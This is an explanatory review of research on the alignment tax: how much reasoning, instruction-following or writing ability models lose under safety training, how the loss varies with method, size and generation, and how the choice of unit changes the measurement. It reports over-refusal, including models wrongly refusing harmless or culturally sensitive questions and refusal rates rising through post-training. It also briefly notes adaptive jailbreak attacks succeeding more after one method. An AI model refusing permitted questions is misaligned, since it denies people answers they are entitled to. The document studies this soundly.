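Huang and colleagues tried to restore its safety with two datasets of 1,000 examples each, using the same training settings for both. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other dataset, a sample from a collection called SafeChain, contains long reasoning that a different model wrote. The researchers then tested the results on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), and on 1,000 harmful questions:

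| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the average by 7.09 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 30.91, leaving the model worse at these tests than before its reasoning training.

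Training on DirectRefusal cut harmful answers by about 60 points and training on SafeChain by about 30, so their alignment taxes were measured at different levels of safety. DirectRefusal reduced reasoning performance more than four times as much as SafeChain did, for twice the reduction in harmful answers, which suggests that it was less efficient. To confirm this, we would need to know how much reasoning performance the model would lose if SafeChain-style training continued until harmful answers fell to 0.8%.

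Safety training can lower a model's capability without making it safer. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from Qwen, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggested that the loss was small because a relative of that model had written SafeChain's answers, so they resembled what the model would have written itself. However, the third model's harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%, a smaller drop than on s1.1-32B.

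Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. Better training methods have since made the trade-off look much more avoidable.

### Smaller losses with STAR-1

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) also used 1,000 examples but chose them far more carefully. They started with about 41,000 harmful requests and had R1 answer each one while consulting a written safety policy on the request's subject. A second model graded the reasoning and the answers. The researchers kept only examples with perfect grades, then reduced that set while preserving a variety of subjects and sources.

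One study gave safety training to five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason by imitating R1. On average, the share of safe answers rose by 40 points, while the average score on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming fell by 1.1 points. The change in individual models' average test scores ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1.3.

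STAR-1 did not always preserve reasoning better than SafeChain. Wang, Tu and colleagues compared 1,000 examples of each on two of the models. On the smaller one, STAR-1 gave both better safety and better reasoning. On the 7-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 produced 93% safe answers, compared with 67% for SafeChain, but it lowered reasoning by 3 points while SafeChain did not lower it at all.

The reasoning tests also didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, two of the STAR-1 models wrongly refused about 31%. Adding harmless examples to the training cut this to about 22%, but the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. A developer who looked only at mathematics and programming scores would have thought the original version had almost no alignment tax.

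Refusals don't account for all of the lost usefulness either. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned and unaligned models in several languages and finds that some of the aligned models' answers are worse even though they aren't refusals. These losses appeared only when judges compared the two models' answers side by side.

### Forgetting and mismatched data

When a neural network trains on something new, it can lose skills it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lin and colleagues treated the alignment tax as a case of such forgetting and compared several remedies. One was to mix pretraining text into the new training, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. This is hard to do thoroughly, because even a sample four times the size of the RLHF data covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

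A simpler method worked better than nearly all the others. Let θ₀ be the model's weights before RLHF and θ the weights after it. The researchers used the weighted average

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α keeps more of the old abilities but gives up some of the reward. For a given reward, the averaged model usually kept more of its abilities than models made with other methods did.

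Some safety datasets cause much more forgetting than others. One explanation is that their examples don't match the model's own way of writing. If people or another model wrote the examples, training teaches the model an unfamiliar style along with safe behaviour, and its reasoning on unrelated problems may suffer.

In February 2026, Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training, they had the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a restatement was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text.

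Their main model was s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the one in the Huang study. They measured reasoning on GPQA, MATH500, school mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With DirectRefusal, they got these results:

| Training on s1.1-7B | Average reasoning | Tax in points | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% |
| Original examples | 18.5% | 39.3 | 99.5% |
| Restated examples | 48.7% | 9.1 | 96.3% |
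| Restated examples, few weights trained | 59.2% | −1.4 | 98.7% |

All three trained versions gave safe answers at least 96% of the time, so their taxes can be compared fairly. With the same harmful questions, the tax fell from 39 points to 9 when the model restated the examples. In a further test with 600 examples, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of restated examples increased from 0% to 100%.

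For the last row of the table, Xie and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones. The loss disappeared, but it is unclear how much the restated examples contributed. When the researchers trained the added weights on the original examples, the model scored exactly the same as the untrained model on three safety tests. The model apparently learned almost nothing about safety in that run, so the run is a poor comparison.

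The largest losses may also include failures to answer in a usable form. After training on a third dataset, R1-ACT, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Most questions on that test have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores below this has probably stopped giving answers that can be graded, regardless of how much it still knows.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that even training on examples in the model's own words causes unnecessary damage. Ordinary training gives every word of an example equal weight, but the start of an answer mostly determines whether the model refuses. When they compared a model with a copy instructed to be safe, the two differed most over the first 10 tokens and much less after about 30. Training on the rest of a long example therefore changes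 the model with little benefit to safety.

In OPSA, the model writes a new answer during training. A copy of the model with safety instructions estimates how likely each possible next token should be, and training moves the model towards those estimates. Where their estimates already match, training barely changes the model.

Fu and colleagues compared three methods on five reasoning models, using prompts from SafeChain for all three. On average across the models, training on another model's answers lowered reasoning scores by 4.5 points, training on the model's own saved answers lowered them by 3.5, and OPSA lowered them by 0.4. OPSA also had the best overall safety score, which penalised wrongful refusals. But on three of the five models, an attack that kept revising its prompts succeeded more often after OPSA than after training on the model's own saved answers.

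### Overlapping directions in the weights

A third explanation is the interference between gradients that Sun and colleagues pursued. With one ability to protect, their method replaces the safety gradient with

g_safe − (⟨g_safe, g⟩ / ‖g‖²) g,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g for that ability. Suppose g is (1, 0) and g_safe is (−3, 4). The first components conflict, so the method changes the safety gradient to (0, 4). The safety step then no longer harms the ability, at least for a very small step.

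On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, two stages of ordinary safety training lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3% to 51.9%. With the gradient method, the score was 64.0%. Safety was about the same. The gradient method scored 97.1% on one test of harmful requests and 63.6% on another, compared with 95.5% and 65.8% for ordinary training. This is good evidence that interference caused much of the loss on IFEval.

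The result for Llama is weaker. Ordinary training cut its IFEval score from 67.3% to 43.3%, and the gradient method brought it back up to 57.7%. But the gradient method also lowered the two safety scores, from 99.9% to 94.5% and from 59.4% to 45.8%, so some of the recovery came from making the model less safe than ordinary training did. The tax also depended heavily on the test. Ordinary training lowered Llama's IFEval score by 24 points but its MMLU score by only 2.

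In November, a different team published *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a related method that changes the safety gradient only if it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. If g_safe were (3, 4) in the example above, the safety step would also improve the protected ability. The February method would still change g_safe to (0, 4) and lose that benefit, while SAVeR² would leave it unchanged. SAVeR² also uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognising a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering useful advice.

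The SAVeR² paper compares six training recipes on the same R1-trained model with 14 billion parameters. Before this training, the model averaged 73.4% on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Afterwards it scored between 64.4% and 73.8%, depending on the recipe, so the tax ranged from 9 points to slightly below zero. The recipe with the highest tax was also the least safe, while SAVeR² had the lowest tax and was the safest. A high tax can therefore reflect an inefficient recipe rather than a high level of safety.

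SAVeR² does not quite eliminate the tax, although its paper claims it does. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score fell by 0.7 points, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. On the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

The true tax may be somewhat larger than these figures, because SAVeR² trains on mathematics and programming problems alongside the safety data, and the starting model did not get that extra practice. A fairer comparison model would train on the same problems without the safety rewards. The researchers instead removed the general reasoning problems from SAVeR²'s training, and the LiveCodeBench score dropped further, to 30.1%, so the practice probably does offset some of the loss.

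The three explanations are compatible. Unfamiliar examples may produce safety gradients that conflict with reasoning gradients, and the model may then forget some of what it knew. The experiments show that each remedy can help, but they don't show how much of the tax each cause accounts for.

### Leaving the safety data out

In all these experiments, the researchers added safety training to an existing model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe, reports a test that left safety data out instead. The developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on their full mixture of examples, then trained it again from the same starting point without the safety datasets. The second run is close to the definition of U, at least for this stage of training.

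| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1% | 74.7% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 31.5% | 32.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.8% | 71.0% |

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points and hardly changed the other scores. The developers described safety as largely independent of the other skills. Their overall average, which includes the safety score, fell from 60.1% to 58.0%. The other 11 results average 57.1% with the safety data and 56.5% without it, a tax of about −0.6 points.

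Such a small difference means little, because there was only one run without the safety data. Five runs of the full recipe with different random seeds varied by 0.3 points in overall average, and three runs on a 70-billion-parameter model varied by 2.6 points. The tax was probably small, but we can't tell whether it was above or below zero.

The *Tulu 3* result may differ so much from those for DirectRefusal because the developers mixed safety examples with the rest of the training data, so the model kept training on mathematics and programming while it learned to refuse. They also included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which helped prevent wrongful refusals. The mixing may not be the whole explanation, though, because the model was not a reasoning model and the test covered only the first step of post-training.

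### The same dataset in different hands

These results make it hard to assign a single alignment tax to a given model. DirectRefusal lowered the score of s1.1-7B by 39 points or not at all, depending on how Xie and colleagues prepared the examples and trained the model. If a developer used the original examples for one generation and restated ones for the next, the tax would fall sharply even if the new base model were no easier to make safe. A poor choice of examples or training method could also hide a real improvement in the base model.

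Two studies can train on the same dataset and still use different recipes. Training on STAR-1 lowered scores by 3 points for a model with 7 billion parameters in the STAR-1 paper, but by 17.1 points for s1.1-7B when Xie and colleagues used it. The models and tests differed, but Xie and colleagues also set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, five times as high as in the STAR-1 paper.

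The SAVeR² team also tested STAR-1 on three of the models its creators had used. They found losses of 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7 points, where the creators had found 1.2, 3.0 and 1.4. The two teams used somewhat different tests, so both sets of figures could be right. But researchers have more reason to carefully tune a method they are proposing than the older ones they compare it with. The large alignment taxes that some papers report for existing methods may therefore be overstated.

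Results can vary a lot even with nominally identical training. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The model's MATH500 score fell by 43 points in the first study and by 18 in the second.

### How well these experiments match commercial practice

Most of these models have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the full R1 is the only very large one. Many had already been through safety training before the experiments. For the instruction-trained Llama and Qwen models, the measured tax therefore covers only the added safety training and leaves out any capability lost in the original round.

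A more serious problem is that most of the studies add safety as a separate last stage. Huang and colleagues based their procedure on a simplified account of how DeepSeek made R1. They noted that, according to DeepSeek, the last stage aimed to make R1 more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. A developer that trains for all of these at once may lose much less capability than one that finishes by training on 1,000 refusals.

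Developers can also teach safety earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen base models on a mixture of safety and general problems before post-training. Attacks succeeded less often, and general ability rose. The rise doesn't show that the tax was negative, because the base models they compared against had not trained on the general problems. But one experiment, on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, isolated the effect of timing by using the same examples in either mid-training or post-training. Moving the examples from post-training to mid-training cut the attack success rate from 22.8% to 7.5% and raised the general ability score from 68.9% to 74.7%.

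If leading developers mix safety training with other training or start it earlier, their models probably lose less capability than those in the sequential experiments. OpenAI's controlled pair is closer to commercial practice, but without capability scores it can't show whether the losses are smaller.

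## Whether the tax shrinks with model size or across generations

There is a good case that the same safety training reduces a large model's capabilities less than a small one's. Larger models learn faster, forget less, and have more room to store safe behaviour without disturbing other abilities. If developers keep making models bigger, the tax should fall with each generation.

Early experiments supported this idea. Recent measurements disagree with one another, partly because researchers use "alignment tax" for very different things.

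### Early experiments with small and large models

Askell and colleagues tested their alignment prompt on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. It improved programming scores only for the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt confused the smaller models. When a text began with toxic language, the prompt also reduced the toxicity of the continuation more as model size increased. For programming and toxicity at least, the larger models lost less capability and gained more safety.

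In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues used RLHF to make models helpful and harmless, then compared them with the raw models on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. RLHF lowered the small models' scores. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than the raw models when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same when it also contained worked examples. Programming scores also fell for small models and rose for large ones.

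These results are weaker evidence about safety training than they first appear, because comparing against a raw model also includes the benefit of usefulness training. When the raw models were given worked examples, the large RLHF models no longer did better. A raw programming model given a few examples did slightly better than the RLHF version.

The experiment may also have favoured large models. People gave most of their feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data resembled what the largest models would have written. Bai and colleagues mentioned this as a possible reason for the difference between sizes.

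Another experiment in the same paper does more to isolate harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained preference models, which score answers in place of a human judge, to minimise

L = L_helpful + λ L_harmless,

where each L on the right is the model's error on one kind of comparison and λ is the weight on harmlessness. When they raised λ from 1 to 10, accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Since they changed only the weight, the extra emphasis on harmlessness must have caused the loss. This is good evidence that larger models can learn both goals with less conflict, although it concerns judging answers and not writing them.

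### A geometric theory of the tax

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) gives a mathematical reason why the tax might shrink with model size. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of d numbers, which we can treat as a point in a d-dimensional space. We call d the model's width, and larger models are usually wider. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis.

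The theory has four main ingredients:

1. The safety direction, v, is an arrow of length 1. Moving the model's representations along it makes the model safer.
2. Each capability has its own direction, c, in which a small move improves that capability fastest. Together, these directions span the capability subspace.
3. Safety training moves the representations by some amount, up to a limit B. The limit stands for the penalty that developers commonly use in RLHF to keep a model close to its starting point.
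4. The tax rate, τ, measures how much of the safety direction lies inside the capability subspace.

If P is the projection onto the capability subspace, then

τ = ‖Pv‖².

The tax rate is 0 if the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction, and 1 if it lies entirely inside the capability subspace. Suppose there is only one capability, and its direction is at 60 degrees to the safety direction. The projection has length cos 60° = 0.5, so τ is 0.25. A developer who refuses to change that capability at all can still achieve a safety gain of

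B√(1 − τ) ≈ 0.87B,

compared with a maximum of B. In this example, a tax rate of 25% means giving up 13% of the possible safety gain. The tax rate is therefore not a number of benchmark points, as T is.

Squaring the projection also discards its sign, so the tax rate is 1 whether v and c point in the same direction or in opposite directions. A step towards safety improves the capability in the first case and reduces it in the second. Young describes a tax rate of 1 as the hardest case, in which any gain in safety requires a loss of capability, but this is true only when the directions are opposite. A high τ therefore shows that safety and capability are closely connected, but not whether the tax is positive or negative. The inner product of gradients that Sun and colleagues used keeps the sign.

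### What happens to the theoretical tax as models get wider

A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it can't put every pair of unrelated concepts at right angles. Some overlap with the safety direction is therefore just crowding, and Young separates it from overlap that comes from the tasks themselves:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The irreducible part, τ₀, remains no matter how wide the model is. Young's example is persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation, such as working out what a reader believes. If a model needs those skills for both, making it wider won't separate persuasion from manipulation.

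The other part, R(d), comes from crowding. Suppose m capabilities have nothing to do with safety, and their directions are random. On average, the squared overlap between the safety direction and any one of them is 1/d, so

R(d) ≈ m/d.

Suppose τ₀ is 0.04 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. With a width of 1,000, the tax rate is about 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. With a width of 10,000, it is about 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. But if the wider model has 1,000 unrelated capabilities, its tax rate is again about 0.14, because the crowding part does not shrink when the number of capabilities grows in proportion to width.

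This condition makes it hard to apply the theory to new generations. Developers build new models largely to add capabilities, and it is unclear how to count capabilities in Young's sense. A new generation may also be no wider than the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to have largely the same base model as K3, so the theory gives no reason to expect less crowding in it.

Young proposes measuring the tax on each task in models of different widths. If the tax on a task keeps falling as width increases, crowding is probably the cause. If it levels off above zero, the task probably has an irreducible overlap with safety. Researchers could then ask whether scale solves alignment for each task separately, instead of arguing about it in general.

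For a fair comparison, researchers would need to train every model to the same level of safety, because the loss depends on how far training moves the model as well as on the angle between the directions. They would also need a benchmark on which even the widest model scores well below the maximum, since otherwise its measured tax could shrink just because its score is close to the maximum. With only two or three model sizes, a slow decline is hard to tell apart from a plateau.

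Young leaves this experiment to future work. The predicted rate of decline depends on treating unrelated directions as random, but real models learn structured representations. The theory also describes small changes and average behaviour. Young thinks the tax for making a model resist determined attackers is probably higher.

### Creative writing: a gap that shrinks with size

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) comes close to the comparison across sizes that Young proposes, although the tax it measures is a loss of unpredictability in fiction. Sui gave models the beginnings of short stories by professional writers, then compared the writer's next sentence with the model's own continuation.

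The main comparison uses a model's surprise at each token, defined as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Less likely tokens therefore have higher surprise. Sui divided the model's average surprise at the writer's sentences by its average surprise at its own. A ratio of 2 means that average surprise was twice as high for the writer's sentences as for the model's.

Post-training usually raised this ratio because it made the models' own stories more predictable. Sui calls the increase an alignment tax. The results for stories from *The New Yorker* include two generations of OLMo, an open family from the research institute AI2:

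| Model | Parameters | Ratio before post-training | Ratio after post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | 1.14 |
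| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | 1.27 |

In all three families, the increase was smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. For OLMo 2, it fell from 38% of the original ratio in the smallest model to 8% in the largest. In Gemma 3, though, the increase was slightly larger at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion. A second collection of stories gave the same overall result. The ratios before post-training hardly changed with model size, so the increase shrank mostly because post-training had less effect on larger models.

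This is the best recent evidence that some cost of post-training falls with model size. But the comparison covers all post-training, so safety training may not be responsible for the cost. Unpredictable writing is also not always better. Sui found that surprise was consistently associated with higher scores from an automated judge of writing quality, but the average correlations were only about 0.07 for the writers' text and 0.11 for the models'.

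The ratio also depends on which model scores the text. A model tends to assign high probability to its own writing, which inflates the ratio. When Sui had a separate Llama model score the text of four post-trained models, the ratios fell from between 2 and 4 to between 1.02 and 1.16. That check included no base models, so it can't show whether the shrinkage with size would remain with an independent scorer.

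Sui puts more weight on a measure that is less sensitive to this problem. It compares how predictable a continuation is with and without the preceding story, which shows how closely the continuation follows from that story. By this measure, the effect of post-training again shrank with size in both OLMo families. In Gemma 3, however, post-training slightly narrowed the gap between model and human writing in the smallest model but widened it in the largest.

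### Refusals on culturally sensitive questions

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They defined the safety tax as the refusal rate on sensitive questions, such as those about domestic violence or religious tolerance, minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. At the end of post-training, models refused on average 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points.

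The result for 17 models mentioned earlier comes from this study. The rank correlation between size and tax was 0.169, where 1 would mean that larger models always had a higher tax. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.60, so the data are compatible with a moderate decline or a fairly strong increase. The study doesn't support the idea that the tax shrinks with size, but it can't rule that out.

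Mixing model families could also hide a trend within each family, because companies use different safety methods. Within the OLMo 3 family, the tax rose from 9.8 points at 7 billion parameters to 25.3 points at 32 billion. In Sui's study, the tax fell between the same two models. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may write less predictable stories and still refuse more sensitive questions. Anyone claiming that the tax shrinks with size therefore needs to specify which loss they mean.

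Zahraei and colleagues also measured the tax after successive stages of post-training. In OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, it rose after preference training and again after the final reinforcement learning stage. The largest OLMo 3 model refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after instruction training, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were no less accurate at the end than after instruction training, which suggests it had become less willing to answer but had not lost the knowledge.

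This matters for trends across generations because post-training has grown. If more post-training makes a model refuse more sensitive questions, a new generation could have a higher tax even if its base model is larger. Some of the growth in post-training may have little to do with safety, though, since the final stage mainly rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check.

The refusal counts contain errors. People reviewed 500 answers that an automated judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% answered the question. Correcting such labels lowered the average tax across all 26 models in the study from 7.3 points to 6.2. The largest corrections were for two small models, with 1.9 and 8 billion parameters, whose high taxes mostly reflected long, hedged replies. These corrections probably make it even harder to argue that small models have a higher tax.

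### Repeated answers

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses the term for a loss of variety in a model's answers. Liu asked models the same factual question 10 times and counted how often all 10 answers meant the same thing. Such repetition defeats a common way of detecting uncertainty, which is to ask a model several times and see whether its answers disagree.

| Model after post-training | Parameters | Questions with only one distinct answer |
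|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 1.0% |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 | 8 billion | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 28.5% |

The Qwen3 base model gave only one distinct answer to 1.0% of the questions, so post-training had a large effect on it. Qwen3 is also the largest model in the table, and because each family appears at only one size, we can't tell whether its size or its training is responsible. Zephyr and Tulu 3 are nearly the same size, yet Zephyr's rate is eight times as high. Their base models differ, but Liu thinks the training recipe is an important part of the explanation.

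The rates depend heavily on the rule for deciding when two answers count as the same. In Liu's main test, 40% of questions produced a single answer under one rule and 79% under another. Repetition also isn't always a loss, since a model that gives the correct answer 10 times out of 10 is more useful than one that gives it only 6 times.

### Did the tax disappear between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3?

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Adil Amin, Zehen Labs, May 2026) makes the most direct recent claim about generations, reporting that changes in training eliminated the alignment tax between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

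Amin defines the tax in an unusual way. The paper follows base models through increasing sizes and compares their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. For two neighbouring sizes in a family,

coupling = (change in TruthfulQA score) / (change in HellaSwag score).

If the larger of two models scores 10 points higher on HellaSwag but 2 points lower on TruthfulQA, the coupling is −0.2. Amin calls a negative coupling an alignment tax because truthfulness falls as reasoning improves. Across eight models in the Pythia family, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989. In many families, the coupling turned positive once the models were large enough.

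This may be a real pattern in how abilities develop, but it isn't the capability a model loses when it is made safe. Amin compares base models of different sizes, without adding or removing any safety training. A positive coupling means that larger models do better on both tests, which is close to Ren and colleagues' finding that TruthfulQA scores rise with capability. A model could have a positive coupling and still lose 10 points on a programming test during safety training.

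The Qwen claim rests mainly on two small models. Amin gives a coupling of 0.025 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.830 for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. These figures seem to come from a related measurement inside the models, because Amin discusses them layer by layer. Amin also reports that reasoning and truthfulness reinforced each other in 3% of the older model's attention heads (the small units within attention layers), compared with 100% of the newer model's.

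However, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters already had a coupling of 0.830, the same as the newer model, so the dip seen in the smallest of these models had disappeared within the older generation. The comparison between generations therefore shows only that Qwen3 avoided a dip at one size, not that it eliminated a tax from the whole family. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Amin reports a smaller improvement, from 0.619 to 0.741.

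Even the improvement at the smallest size has no clear cause. Amin credits the curation of training data alone in one caption, but writes in the main text that the effect of data could not be fully separated from other changes to the recipe, and calls the comparison "not a controlled ablation". Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in several ways at once, so the comparison is confounded in the same way as one between any two releases.

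Amin's results are still relevant to safety if better pretraining data makes base models more truthful. A developer might then need less safety training to reach a given level of truthfulness, and that part of the tax could fall. To show that it fell, Amin would need to train both generations to the same level of truthfulness and measure how much capability each lost.

Amin also argues that reasoning and truthfulness conflict less in wider models. Dividing both test scores by model width turned the correlation between them from negative to positive in all five families tested. But as Amin acknowledges, dividing two scores by the same growing number can itself create a positive correlation, so this result is weak support for Young's prediction about width.

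### Size and generation are different comparisons

Models of different sizes within a family are usually trained on similar data with similar recipes, so comparing them gives some idea of how size affects the tax. A new generation may differ in data, recipe and amount of post-training, even at the same size. The tax can therefore fall with size within each generation and still rise from one generation to the next.

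In Sui's results for OLMo, post-training raised the surprise ratio less in the larger models of both generations. But at the same size, it raised the ratio more in the newer generation: 1.10 compared with 0.83 at 7 billion parameters, and 0.84 compared with 0.17 at 32 billion.

Let T(n, g) be this tax for a model with n billion parameters in generation g. Someone who replaces the small OLMo 2 model with the large OLMo 3 model changes both size and generation:

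T(32, 3) − T(7, 2) = [T(7, 3) − T(7, 2)] + [T(32, 3) − T(7, 3)] = 0.27 − 0.26 = 0.01.

The first bracket is the effect of the new generation at a fixed size, and the second is the effect of a larger model within that generation. Here the two effects almost cancel, although someone who knew only that the tax falls with size would have expected a clear improvement.

This doesn't show that newer models generally have a higher tax. On Sui's preferred measure, the effect of post-training was larger in OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters but slightly smaller at 32 billion. AI2 also changed its post-training recipe between the two generations, and changing the recipe can greatly alter the tax even on the same base model. The higher tax in OLMo 3 may therefore come from the new recipe rather than from a base model that is harder to align.

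Size trends are even harder to apply to commercial models. The largest models in these recent comparisons have about 32 billion parameters. Companies often don't publish the size of their own models, so Zahraei and colleagues had to leave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 out of their size analysis. GPT-5 had a safety tax close to zero on their questions and gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive ones. Its size could be the reason, but so could OpenAI's switch to safe completion, which was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals.

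## How the choice of unit can make the tax rise or fall

Suppose a company releases two generations of a model that are equally safe, and trains a twin of each without safety training. It then knows the tax for each generation, but whether the tax fell can still depend on the unit. From one generation to the next, the loss in benchmark points can shrink while the percentage increase in errors grows, even though both are calculated from the same four scores.

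### Points near the top of a benchmark

As scores approach the ceiling of 100%, the same loss of ability costs fewer points. Test designers often describe the relation between ability and accuracy with a logistic curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)),

where a is the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the test. An ability of 0 gives 50% accuracy, and an ability of 3 gives about 95%. Suppose safety training lowers ability by exactly 0.5 in every generation:

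| Ability without safety training | Score without it (U) | Score with it (Y) | Tax in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3% | 1.8 | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 12.2 | 24% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% | 2.8 | 60% |

If one generation has an ability of 0 and the next an ability of 3, the tax falls from 12.2 points to 2.8, even though safety training lowers both abilities by the same amount. On a test that is very hard for the first generation, the tax can instead rise from 1.8 points to 12.2. The curve's slope is U(1 − U), which is greatest at 50%, so a small loss of ability lowers the score most there.

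To remove this effect, we can convert each score back into ability with

a = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

and subtract. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, SafeChain cost s1.1-32B 10 points on AIME 2024 but only 4.2 on MATH500, where its scores were much closer to the ceiling. On the ability scale, the two losses are 0.44 and 0.45. The close match is partly luck, since AIME has only 30 problems and the loss on GPQA was 0.29, but it shows how much of an apparent difference can come from the ceiling.

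Ability is the best of these units for asking whether safety training does less damage to newer models, but converting scores to ability relies on the logistic curve, which may not fit a real test. If 2% of a test's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, and the formula misjudges small differences near that score. The result depends less on the formula if the test is hard enough that neither generation comes close to the ceiling.

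### Tasks lost and errors added

The tax in points is an absolute loss. A relative tax divides it by something else, either the tasks the model would have completed without safety training or the errors it would have made:

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score without safety training | 50% | 96% |
| Score with safety training | 45% | 94% |
| Tax in points | 5 | 2 |
| Share of successes lost | 10% | 2% |
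| Increase in errors | 10% | 50% |
| Loss on the ability scale | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The tax fell by more than half in points and by about four fifths as a share of successes, but it rose fivefold when measured by added errors.

Measured in percentage points, the tax is how many more tasks in every hundred the model would complete without safety training. A company that gives the model 10,000 separate tasks loses 500 successes with the first generation and 200 with the second, so it has good reason to say the tax fell.

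The increase in errors matters more to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised, especially on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes 0.96²⁰, or 44%, of such tasks. At 94% per step, it completes 29%, so a 2-point tax on each step is a 15-point tax on the whole task. The first-generation models almost never finish a 20-step task with or without safety training, so for this customer the tax has risen from close to zero to 15 points.

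### Months of progress

We can also express the tax in time by dividing it by the rate of progress. A 3-point tax equals three months of progress if scores rise by one point a month, but only one month if they rise by three points a month.

A tax in months is the time a developer's safety-trained model will take to reach the score it could have had today without safety training. When progress speeds up, that time shrinks even if safety training lowers the score as much as before. The tax can therefore fall for the same reason that released scores rise, so the fall shouldn't count as evidence of better safety methods.

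The shorter wait may not help the developer compete either. A rival that skips safety training also improves by three points a month, so it is still three points ahead when the careful developer reaches the rival's old score. If customers choose between the models on sale at the time, the gap in points matters more to them than the gap in months.

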